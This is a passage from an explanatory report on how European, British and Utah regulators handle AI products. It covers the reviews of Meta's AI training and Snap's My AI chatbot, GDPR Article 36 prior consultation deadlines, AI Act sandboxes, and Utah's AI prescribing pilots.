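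Meta then revised its plan and sent the DPC new documents, with 27 May 2025 as the starting date. The DPC collected comments from the other authorities and made recommendations. On 21 May it listed what Meta had changed:

- Users received notifications in both 2024 and 2025, with a longer notice period.
- The objection form was easier to use, worked inside the apps, and had been available for more than a year.
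- Meta had updated its measures for de-identifying data and filtering both the training data and the model's output.
- It had also updated its DPIA, its assessment of legitimate interests, and an analysis of whether it could reuse the posts for a new purpose.

Meta still did not ask for consent, noyb's main demand. The DPC called the measures "significant" but did not say that the training was lawful. It said it would continue to assess compliance and required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards were working. The news service Agence Europe headlined its story *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training*, although the DPC had not used the word "approve".

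Opponents acted without waiting for the DPC, and noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) wrote to Meta that the company had not shown why it needed the data or why its interests outweighed people's rights. The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction.

The court refused the request on 23 May. After the brief examination usual in interim proceedings, the judges found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and they cited the Irish regulator's position in support. Hamburg's commissioner had meanwhile begun an urgency procedure that could have stopped Meta from training on German users' data for three months. He dropped it on 27 May, the day training began, and said he preferred a common European evaluation.

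Meta thus carried out its plan 11 months late, with better notices and an easier way for users to object. The DPC had not promised to publish the October report, and no public version seems to exist. On 16 March 2026 the DPC issued a decision on one of the 11 complaints, which noyb lists as "Lost" without giving the reasons. That decision does not settle the other complaints, and a court could still disagree with the DPC.

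### Google's chatbot and X's

A year before Meta's difficulties with the DPC, Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot, Bard, because it had told the regulator too little. In June 2023 it informed the DPC that Bard would launch that same week, and the DPC objected that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a DPIA. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after changing what users were told and what they could control. It also agreed to send the DPC a report after three months.

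On 12 September 2024 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2, one of the models behind Bard, to determine whether Google should have carried out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop the model, and whether it had. The 2023 briefing on the chatbot's launch could not have settled this, because Google had already finished training PaLM 2. A company that briefs a regulator shortly before launch can still adjust its notices and settings, but it has already trained the model.

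In the summer of 2024, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, discovered that it had switched on a setting that let it train its chatbot, Grok, on their public posts. X did this while it was still talking to the DPC, which said that the two had been in contact for months and that the rollout surprised it. In August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court to stop the training.

X agreed within days to suspend its use of European users' posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024. DLA Piper's *Ireland* reports that the DPC welcomed the agreement. noyb was not satisfied and filed complaints in eight countries the following Monday (Fortune, 2024). The court case ended on 4 September, after X agreed to make its undertaking permanent.

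X's promise was much stronger than Meta's pause because X gave a formal undertaking in court proceedings, while Meta had announced a decision it could later change. But the undertaking covered posts from about three months and did not settle whether X could train on other posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. By early December 2026, the DPC does not seem to have published a decision in either this inquiry or the one into Google's PaLM 2, which it had opened more than two years earlier.

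The DPC lists a recommended pause and a court order among the tools it used in the same "engagement approach". A company that agrees to talk therefore remains subject to the regulator's legal powers, and X's case shows how quickly a regulator can use them. The three cases are too few and too different to show whether a fuller briefing makes an inquiry less likely.

### The British regulators

Meta also briefed the ICO, which had its own concerns about the 2024 plan. The regulator said in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), published on the day of the pause, that it had passed on British users' concerns and asked Meta to review its plans. Meta simplified the objection form, gave people longer to use it, and announced in September that it would start training on British posts.

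The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) quotes Meta as saying it had "engaged positively" with the ICO. On 13 September the ICO (2024) said that it "has not provided regulatory approval for the processing" and that Meta was responsible for ensuring and demonstrating compliance.

Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation that had asked the ICO to investigate and to order Meta to stop, thought this made little practical difference. In *ICO fails UK Meta users*, it argued that the ICO had let Meta go ahead all the same. Replying to the group's complaint, the ICO's head of public affairs repeated that there was no approval, but added that Meta's changes made the ICO "confident in our ongoing regulatory approach" (O'Callaghan, 2024, *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*). The group could reasonably conclude that an order was unlikely. The letter also gave Meta some reassurance,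 though a court would hardly treat it as a promise.

British users' posts went into training about eight months before EU users' posts did, probably in part because the ICO did not have to consult authorities in other countries.

By 2026 the regulators' attention had moved to personal AI agents, which can send emails, book travel and buy things for their users. Such agents concern the ICO for personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for financial services, and Ofcom for communications. These regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to such agents.

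On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the Minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and on what they expect of firms bringing agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes its central complaint that some firms had approached the regulators in good time and cooperated, but firms had not always been prompt or frank with every regulator concerned. A firm that has briefed the ICO thoroughly may have told the FCA nothing about an agent that can handle a user's money.

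Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later, and the regulators responded the same day. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said that the ICO had been clear with Meta before launch about its legal responsibilities, and that Meta remained responsible for complying with the law. Meta had also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so the ICO will continue to receive information as the product changes, which a single briefing before launch cannot provide.

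*UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the CMA had talked to Meta for weeks and that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said it now needed to examine how Muse worked in practice and would "not hesitate to act". The British version cannot at first read users' bank statements or balances, and Meta said it would add banking connections only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

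Similar talks are under way in Ireland. On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) announced that it had been engaging in recent weeks with global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

### Those outside the briefing

A briefing involves a company and one authority. Even if that authority is satisfied, several others can still challenge the product, and the briefing does not bind them.

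Users and campaign groups have their own right to complain under the GDPR. They usually learn of a plan when the company announces it, so their objections arrive late in the company's timetable. In Meta's case, the complaints came more than two months after the first contact with the DPC and less than three weeks before the planned start. An earlier public announcement might have brought the complaints forward, but an earlier meeting with the regulator would not have.

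Courts interpret the law for themselves. The Cologne judges agreed with the DPC, or at least with what they took its position to be, but they could have granted the injunction two days after the DPC's statement. The DPC could not have prevented this, and Meta would have had to obey the order regardless of what it had discussed with the DPC.

The other national authorities can object to the DPC's draft decisions and take a dispute to the EDPB, which can overrule the DPC. The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025) reports that the DPC challenged the extent of this power and lost. The EU's General Court held that the board may require the DPC to carry out new investigations. The case grew out of 2018 complaints against Meta, so a company may wait years to learn whether its lead authority's view will prevail.

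The DPC told the awards jury that, thanks to the EDPB's opinion, companies now knew its advice was "an agreed and harmonised approach across Europe". The criteria are agreed, but it is much less certain that authorities would apply them to a particular product in the same way. Hamburg's commissioner already had the EDPB's opinion in May 2025 and still considered a separate ban.

### Two complaints about the system

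Meta complains that it cannot predict what regulators will do. It told them about its plan in March 2024, changed the plan in response to their comments and notified its users, but still received a request to stop less than two weeks before the plan was due to start. In September, Meta, Spotify and other signatories of an open letter criticised "fragmented and inconsistent" decisions and asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear" ones (Fortune, 2024).

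Schrems replied in The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* that Meta could launch its AI with users' valid consent and "just chooses not to do so". noyb had also pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had rejected Meta's reliance on legitimate interests for advertising. Training a model is a different use, and the EDPB later accepted that legitimate interests can justify it, but in spring 2024 Meta had good reason to know that its legal basis was open to dispute.

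Meta has a better case on timing. By the time of the request, the DPC had known of the plan for about three months, and Meta had told hundreds of millions of people about it. The regulator could have asked for a delay before the notices went out if it had serious doubts in April, or consulted other authorities sooner if the doubts came from them in June. The DPC responded by obtaining the opinion, which gave Meta clearer criteria for its second attempt. Meta could also have postponed the notices until it had a written answer.

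noyb's complaint is almost the reverse. It objects that a regulator and a company settle the fate of other people's data in private, and that the same regulator then decides those people's complaints. The dates in the Norwegian case illustrate the problem. According to noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the group received the DPC's preliminary draft decision on 20 May 2025, one day before the DPC's public statement, and replied on 28 May, one day after the training began. In another of the cases the draft had arrived in April, which left more time. By then noyb's criticism extended to other authorities as well. *NOYB sends Meta a cease and desist letter over Ai optimization* accuses some of them of acting as a "messenger for Meta" by merely telling people to opt out.

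Regulators answer that private talks get results. The DPC can point out that users had longer notice and a better objection form before training started, whereas a formal inquiry might have taken years. The ICO's argument about candour is also plausible, since a company that expects its risk assessment to become public will probably write a less honest one.

That argument justifies keeping the company's documents secret, but it is a much weaker reason for an authority to withhold its own conclusions. In June 2024 the DPC could have said which issues it had raised and that it had approved nothing, without revealing anything confidential about Meta's systems. Its May 2025 statement came closer, with a dated account of the contacts and a list of changes. The ICO denied in a single sentence that it had given approval.

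## Prior consultation under Article 36 of the GDPR

Article 36 of the GDPR provides a formal alternative to the informal briefing. It specifies the information to be submitted and sets a time limit for the authority to respond. The UK kept the procedure after leaving the EU, in the UK GDPR, its own version of the regulation.

### The risk assessment

The procedure starts with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which many AI products need. Prystai, in *DPIA considerations for dual-role AI providers*, cites European regulators' guidance that a company should generally write a DPIA if its plan meets two or more of the listed risk criteria. These include new technology, large amounts of data and vulnerable people, so a chatbot open to teenagers easily meets that threshold. Prystai adds that a developer may need several DPIAs, because training a model affects the people in the training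 data while running the service affects its users.

Under Article 35, a DPIA must describe what the company will do with the data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. Companies commonly rate each risk by likelihood and severity, list their safeguards, and then rate the risk again to get the residual risk.

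Suppose a company's chatbot will store conversations, and the company expects users to mention their illnesses. If a filter reliably deletes health details before storage, the company may rate the residual risk as medium and launch without consulting the authority. If the filter misses many of these details and nothing better exists, the residual risk stays high, and the company must consult the authority or change the plan, for instance by not storing conversations.

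Article 36 requires consultation where a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows that planned data processing would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce the risk. Read literally, this would cover any processing that is high-risk before safeguards, and authorities would receive almost every DPIA. Regulators read it more narrowly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asks for consultation only where "residual high risks" remain after safeguards, and Britain's ICO applies the same test.

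In practice, the duty to consult depends on how the company fills in one column of a table, and the GDPR gives no numerical threshold for "high". The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a common template in April to try to make the assessments more uniform. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template*, the form ends with a formal decision to approve the plan, with or without conditions, reject it or refer it to the authority. A company using the template would at least have to record which of these it chose.

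### The file and the deadline

*Article 36 Prior consultation* lists what the company must send:

- the DPIA itself
- the purposes and means of the processing
- the safeguards
- where relevant, the contact details of its data protection officer and the division of responsibilities between the companies involved
- anything else the authority requests

For a chatbot built on another company's model, the division of responsibilities can be complicated, because users' messages pass through both companies' systems.

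The Greek data protection authority, the HDPA, also wants the company to explain why it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, given the available technology and its cost, and why it needs to go ahead anyway. The Data Protection Commission welcomes advance notice of a file because this helps it assign staff and may shorten the wait.

If the authority thinks the plan would infringe the GDPR, it must give written advice within eight weeks of receiving the request. It can add six weeks for a complex case, but it must tell the company about the extension, and the reasons for it, within one month of receiving the request. It can also pause these deadlines while it waits for information it has asked for.

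If an authority receives a consultation request about a chatbot on 1 March, it has until 26 April to advise. It can extend that deadline to 7 June if it announces the extension by 1 April. If it then asks how the company checks users' ages, and pauses the deadline for the three weeks the company takes to reply, the extended deadline moves to 28 June.

| | No suspension | Three-week suspension |
|---|---|---|
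| Eight weeks | 26 April | 17 May |
| Fourteen weeks | 7 June | 28 June |

A company that planned to launch in May could therefore still be waiting at the end of June. Article 36 sets no maximum length for suspensions, so an incomplete file can cause a longer delay than the extension.

The advice may recommend changes, such as a shorter storage period or a better age check. The authority can also use any of its powers under Article 58 of the GDPR, including warning the company that the planned processing is likely to break the law, ordering changes, and banning the processing temporarily or permanently. The advice is not an order, but a company that ignores it will struggle to argue later that it did not know of the problem.

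### If the authority does not reply

If the company has heard nothing by the end of 28 June, it cannot tell why. The authority may have found the plan acceptable, in which case Article 36 does not require it to write, or it may have run out of time.

If the authority does not respond in time, the company still has no approval. Article 36 sets a deadline for the authority's advice but no consequence for missing it. Under Recital 94, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the authority can still intervene after the deadline, including by prohibiting the processing. A claim of legitimate expectation would also fail, because it requires a precise assurance and the authority has said nothing.

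By filing, the company meets its duty to consult, and its openness may count in its favour if the authority later sets a fine. It can probably also launch once the period has run out, since Article 36 does not require it to wait for a reply that the authority may not have to give. Launching the day after filing would be much riskier because, although the article contains no express standstill, a company that does not wait for any advice has hardly consulted the authority.

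A written reply that the plan looks lawful would give the company more assurance. The authority is free to send one, but it would cover only the product described in the file, as any assurance would.

Article 36 also lets EU countries adopt a stricter rule, requiring prior authorisation for processing in the public interest, including in social protection and public health. A ministry that wants to use AI to assess benefit claims might therefore need permission, if national law says so, while a commercial chatbot with millions of users does not.

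### Why companies rarely file

The British figures are small. The ICO said in response to a freedom of information request that it received 4 DPIAs in the financial year 2018/19, 3 in 2019/20, 10 in 2020/21 and 4 in 2021/22. In response to another request, it reported 4 prior consultations in 2022/23 in which organisations could not mitigate a high risk. The two responses may not measure exactly the same thing, but together they total about 25 cases in five years, from every kind of organisation.

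These figures end in March 2023, just as generative AI was reaching large numbers of users, and they do not show how many of the files concerned AI. They also cover only the UK, and filings in Ireland could follow a different pattern.

The numbers are probably low mainly because the company itself decides whether the duty applies. To file, it must state in writing that its product puts people at high risk and that it cannot fix this, then send the document to the body that can ban the product. If it rates the same risk as medium, it keeps the DPIA on file and launches. A company can prefer the medium rating without being dishonest, since many of these ratings are matters of judgment and the people making them usually want the product to succeed.

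Skipping a required consultation is itself an infringement, for which EU authorities can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority will seldom discover the omission if it has never seen the DPIA.

The time involved also deters AI companies from prior consultation, because they can develop a feature in less than the fourteen weeks an extended consultation takes. An informal briefing, such as those Meta and Google gave the Irish regulator, lets a company hear officials' concerns without conceding that a high risk remains.

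The numbers may also be low because the prospect of a consultation pushes companies to add safeguards until the residual risk really is medium. In that case, few filings would be a sign that the rule is working. Filing counts cannot show whether companies reduced the risk or just gave it a convenient score. To find out, a regulator would have to read the DPIAs that companies did not send, as the ICO did with Snap.

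### Snap's My AI

Snap runs Snapchat, a messaging app that had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023. Its chatbot, My AI, uses OpenAI's technology. When a user asks a question, Snap sends it to OpenAI along with some earlier questions and details such as the user's city and whether the user is under 18. If the question suggests the user might buy something, Snap also shares it with Microsoft, which supplies a relevant advertisement.

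The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives an unusually full account of how Snap assessed the risks. Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It completed its first DPIA on 24 February and launched My AI three days later for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid service. It extended the feature to all British users on 19 April. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5% of the app's daily users in Britain, but about 35.5% of My AI's while only subscribers had it.

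In that first DPIA, Snap rated harm to teenagers as "probable" and "significant", and the overall risk as high. It also rated the residual risk as high and "accepted" it. Going by the document alone, Snap had to consult the ICO before launching, and it did not. If Snap had requested consultation on the day it finished the DPIA, the ICO's first deadline to respond would have been 21 April, two days after the launch to all users.

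Snap asked for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. The ICO then asked informally for the DPIA. Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that the company was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO responded with an information notice, which is a formal demand, and by 5 June it had unredacted copies of four versions. It opened an investigation later that month.

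On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out what a regulator intends to order and invites the company to respond. In the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the regulator stressed that its findings were provisional. It thought that Snap had broken Article 36 by not consulting, and that the DPIA fell short on all four parts that Article 35 requires:

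- Snap had not adequately described the processing, including how it used people's questions for advertising.
- It had not considered how generative AI changed the kind of data it handled, and so whether the processing was necessary and proportionate.
- It had not properly assessed the risks of marketing to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of users not understanding the technology.
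- It had not set out measures for the greater risks to teenagers, or explained why it had removed a warning in the app against sharing confidential information.

The proposed order would have required Snap to stop using British users' data for My AI until it had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the document complied. Article 36 has no such approval step, so the ICO would have been adding one for this product alone.

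Snap sent a fifth DPIA on 22 November, with far more detail on the data flows and specific measures for children. Snap also argued that the "high" risk rating was an error that had been made in the first DPIA and carried unnoticed into the next three. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings on 22 to 24 February had concluded that the risk to children was medium.

In its decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO remarked that Snap had repeated an error of this importance four times despite calling its process "careful, thorough and rigorous". It still accepted Snap's explanation that it had actually judged the risk to be medium, which meant Snap had no duty to consult. The ICO also found that the fifth DPIA met Article 35, so there were no grounds for the order.

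This was a generous reading of Article 36, which refers to what the DPIA "indicates", because four versions had indicated a high risk. The ICO relied on what Snap's managers had concluded in their meetings, and its reasoning on Article 36 did not depend on whether they were right. On this approach, a regulator that thinks a company's rating is too low has to challenge the quality of the assessment under Article 35, as the ICO had done in October. A strict reading would have achieved little, however, because the ICO already had the DPIA and had spent months examining the product.

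The decision covered only Snap's compliance with Articles 35 and 36 as of 22 November 2023. The ICO made no finding on whether My AI complied with data protection law in general. It also did not find that earlier versions of Snap's assessment had been good enough, so My AI had been available for almost nine months before Snap had an assessment that the regulator accepted. Snap never received a final order to switch the chatbot off. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

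Companies also learn from the case to check the residual risk column before anyone outside sees it. This lesson is less welcome because a careless company can simply avoid the word "high" instead of assessing the risk properly, as a careful one will.

### Changes under discussion in the EU and the UK

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 35 in November 2025, in the data protection part of its "digital omnibus" package, which is separate from the AI part that postponed the high-risk rules. National authorities currently publish their own lists of activities that require a DPIA. The proposal would replace these with one EU list, add an EU list of activities that need no DPIA, and introduce a common template and method.

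The institutions disagree about who should control these documents. The Commission wanted the EDPB to draft them, but wanted the power to revise and adopt them itself. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed common rules but wanted the EDPB in charge, as Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* explains. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, moved closer to their position. The EDPB would establish and publish the lists, and the Commission could give the template legal force.

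Neither the Commission's proposal nor the June draft amends Article 36, but they could still affect it indirectly. A company that no longer needs a DPIA would not have to consider consultation, while a common assessment method might make it harder for companies to rate a high risk as medium. The time limits would stay the same, and their expiry would still not count as approval.

The EU member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own, though its negotiators presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). White reported on 22 October, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks between the institutions can begin only once the Parliament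 agrees its position.

The UK came closer to changing Article 36 itself. The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have made consultation optional, but it lapsed before the 2024 general election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, kept the duty to consult. The Act's data protection provisions are now in force, and the ICO still tells organisations that if they cannot reduce a high risk, they must consult it before going ahead.

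## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials work with a company for months under an agreed plan, whereas a company that consults a data protection authority under Article 36 of the GDPR may never hear back. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to write a report at the end and, under certain conditions, protects the company from fines. Other sandboxes offer fewer or different commitments.

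### A hiring tool in an EU sandbox

Suppose a start-up is building a tool that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The company does not know how thoroughly it must test for bias, or how easily a recruiter must be able to overrule the ranking, so it applies to the sandbox in its country.

Article 58 of the Act requires fair and transparent selection criteria and an answer to applicants within three months. Small companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. To keep national schemes consistent, the Commission must adopt common rules on selection, monitoring, exit and termination (European Commission, *Article 58*).

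After the start-up is admitted, it agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. *Chapter VI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the plan as covering the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work. Under the plan, the hiring tool might first rank 2,000 old applications, and the start-up would compare the rankings with the recruiters' original decisions. Two employers might then use the tool for three months while a recruiter still reads every application.

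WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains that the authority must give guidance, supervision and support in identifying risks during the tests. If the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the start-up must fix the problem. If no effective fix exists, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation, and must then inform the AI Office.

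At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If the start-up asks, the authority also gives it written proof of what it completed successfully. The start-up can use both documents to show that the tool complies with the Act.

Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, and notified bodies, which certify some products before sale, must take the documents "positively into account". The stated purpose is to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The duty concerns how these bodies weigh the evidence and does not dictate their conclusion, so an authority could read a favourable report carefully and still find the tool unlawful. The provider of a hiring tool normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so the report will help it most if somebody questions the tool later.

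Under a paragraph of Article 57 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission may read the report only if the company agrees, and the report may be published only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree.

### What the protection from fines covers

Article 57 of the AI Act bars authorities from fining a sandbox participant for infringing the Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance.

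The hiring tool reads CVs, so the national data protection authority must be involved. Suppose the authority advises the start-up to delete applications after six months, and the start-up does so. The labour inspectorate, which in this example enforces the rules against discrimination at work, takes no part.

| Who might act against the start-up | Protection under Article 57 |
|---|---|
| The authority running the sandbox | No fines under the AI Act, if the start-up meets the conditions |
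| The data protection authority, which supervised and advised | No fines under data protection law |
| The labour inspectorate, which took no part | None |
| An applicant who suffers damage because of the test | None |

The start-up therefore has reason to ask at the beginning which authorities will join. Even those that join give up only the power to fine it, and they can still order it to change the tool or stop using it.

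Within these limits, the protection is firmer than any assurance an official could give in a meeting. A company relying on legitimate expectation must show that it received a precise and lawful assurance, while a sandbox participant can point to the regulation itself. The participant still has to prove that it followed the plan and the guidance, so it should keep a record of both.

The protection is worth less than it appears until 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools. Until then, the sandbox's main benefits are advice and, if the data protection authority takes part, protection under data protection law.

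### The new deadline and the AI Office

The original AI Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus on AI entered into force six days before that deadline, on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It gave national authorities until 2 August 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

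The new dates put the sandboxes four months ahead of the first high-risk rules, whereas the old timetable started both on the same day. Four months is still very short. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the start-up applies the same day, the start-up may wait until 2 November for an answer. It would then have a month to agree a plan, run the tests and receive a report before the rules apply.

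The omnibus also lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission originally proposed that this sandbox would operate from 2028, as the law firm CMS described in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

It is hard to say how many national AI sandboxes are operating in December 2026. *Unlocking Innovation AI Regulatory Sandboxes Across the EU*, an undated survey that seems to be from 2025, lists working sandboxes in Denmark and Spain. Spain built its scheme for high-risk systems under a 2023 royal decree, while Denmark's focused on data protection and planned to add the AI Act later. Austria was still evaluating the idea, and Bulgaria and Ireland had mentioned sandboxes in strategy documents without a concrete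 framework. Other countries may have opened sandboxes since, but the postponement removed the pressure to do so in 2026.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects member states to struggle with capacity, coordination and making sandboxes attractive to companies. These problems make each other worse. An authority with few AI specialists can admit few companies and will advise them slowly, so companies with a quicker way to market will not wait.

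Governments are also trying to align sandboxes in all sectors. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation to do this, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) calls "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The member states agreed on common principles on 4 December, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The recommendation is not binding, so it gives companies no protection beyond what Article 57 provides.

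### Comfort in Britain, guidance in Norway

Britain's ICO opened a sandbox in 2019 for products that use personal data in new ways. On entry, participants received a statement that an accidental breach during development would not immediately lead to regulatory action. At the end, they could ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort", in which the ICO confirmed that, based on the information the company had supplied, it had seen no indication that the product would break data protection law.

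In its statement, the ICO reported what it had seen but did not promise how it would treat the product, so the statement is weaker than a commitment not to act. It still gives a company much more than the ICO gave Meta in 2024, when the ICO publicly denied having approved Meta's training plans. If the ICO later fined a company for a feature that ICO staff had examined in the sandbox, the statement would be useful evidence in the company's defence.

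Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, started a sandbox for AI in 2020. It offers free guidance, cannot exempt anyone from the GDPR, and publishes a report on each project. NAV, the national welfare agency, took part because it wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The project concluded that NAV could probably use such a tool but that its legal basis for training one on people's records was doubtful. This conclusion gave NAV no legal protection, but NAV learned of the problem before putting a system into service, and other public bodies could read the reasoning.

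### Utah's written agreements

Utah signs contracts that exempt a company from a rule for a limited time. The process begins with a conversation for which the company needs no documents, followed by a short proposal, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The office cannot grant relief alone, because the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

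The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires every agreement to specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the relief granted, what users must be told, and what the company reports to the state. The office must audit the company regularly. A first agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time. The Act also allows a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing rule applies to an AI product without setting the rule aside. This may be more useful to a company whose only problem is an unclear rule.

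Utah signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, the Division promises that it "will forgo any enforcement action" under named provisions as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The promise also covers doctors whose names appear on the renewals. It resembles a no-action letter, and few AI companies have obtained such a clear commitment from a regulator.

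The state can nevertheless withdraw the protection at any time and for any reason, with effect from when the company receives notice. The contract leaves open whether the Division could punish renewals issued before the notice. Doctronic would have a strong argument against this, since the state had authorised those renewals in writing.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes a step further because the AI issues first prescriptions. Adults in Utah can use an app to obtain creams and other topical treatments for acne that is not severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

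- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently. At first, two physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no failure of the automatic blocks that stop the AI from treating, for example, pregnant patients. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. The signed agreement and its attached safety protocol bind Nolla, so checking whether the company has complied requires reading those documents.

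The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Patients can sue, and all laws that the agreement does not expressly waive still apply. The agreement also states that it is not an endorsement or approval, and Nolla may not imply otherwise in its advertising. ASCO AI in Oncology nevertheless reported that the company had received "regulatory approval". A news agency had similarly reported that the Irish regulator approved Meta's training.

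### Who else can object in Utah

A state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the FDA, the federal drug regulator. In July 2026, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's programme for renewals. That signal is a much weaker assurance than Utah's signed promise, and it came before anyone in the state was using an AI for first prescriptions.

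Utah's Medical Licensing Board also objected to the Doctronic trial. On 20 April 2026 it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The recommendation came in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the board's role was advisory, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

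The state later tightened the pilot. Doctronic could originally seek to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines, and two drugs have come off its list. The board has also set up a working group that sees new proposals before the state approves them. These changes mean that a company can face stricter terms after it has signed and launched. They also mean, for patients, that somebody is looking at the results while the pilot is still small.

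### What the evidence shows

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has run a sandbox since 2016 in which selected firms try out new financial services on a limited number of real customers. The best-known study of a sandbox, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, Bank for International Settlements, 2020), examines the effect of this one. After entry, participating firms raised 15% more capital than firms that did not enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

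Regulators choose promising firms, which might have attracted investors anyway. The researchers therefore compared early participants with firms that entered in later rounds, and participants with similar firms that never entered. The results held in both comparisons. The first is more convincing because all of those firms were eventually selected.

However, the study measured the money firms raised, and investors may value a product that harms its customers. It did not test whether sandbox firms broke fewer rules or treated people better. It is also uncertain whether AI companies would gain as much. A financial firm generally needs authorisation before it can serve anyone, so a sandbox lets it start sooner, whereas most AI developers can launch without permission.

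Reviews of other sandboxes are more cautious. *State of play and implementation challenges* (European Parliament's research service, 2026) cites a World Bank study of financial technology that confirmed benefits for regulators, companies and consumers. The World Bank also warned that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh those benefits.

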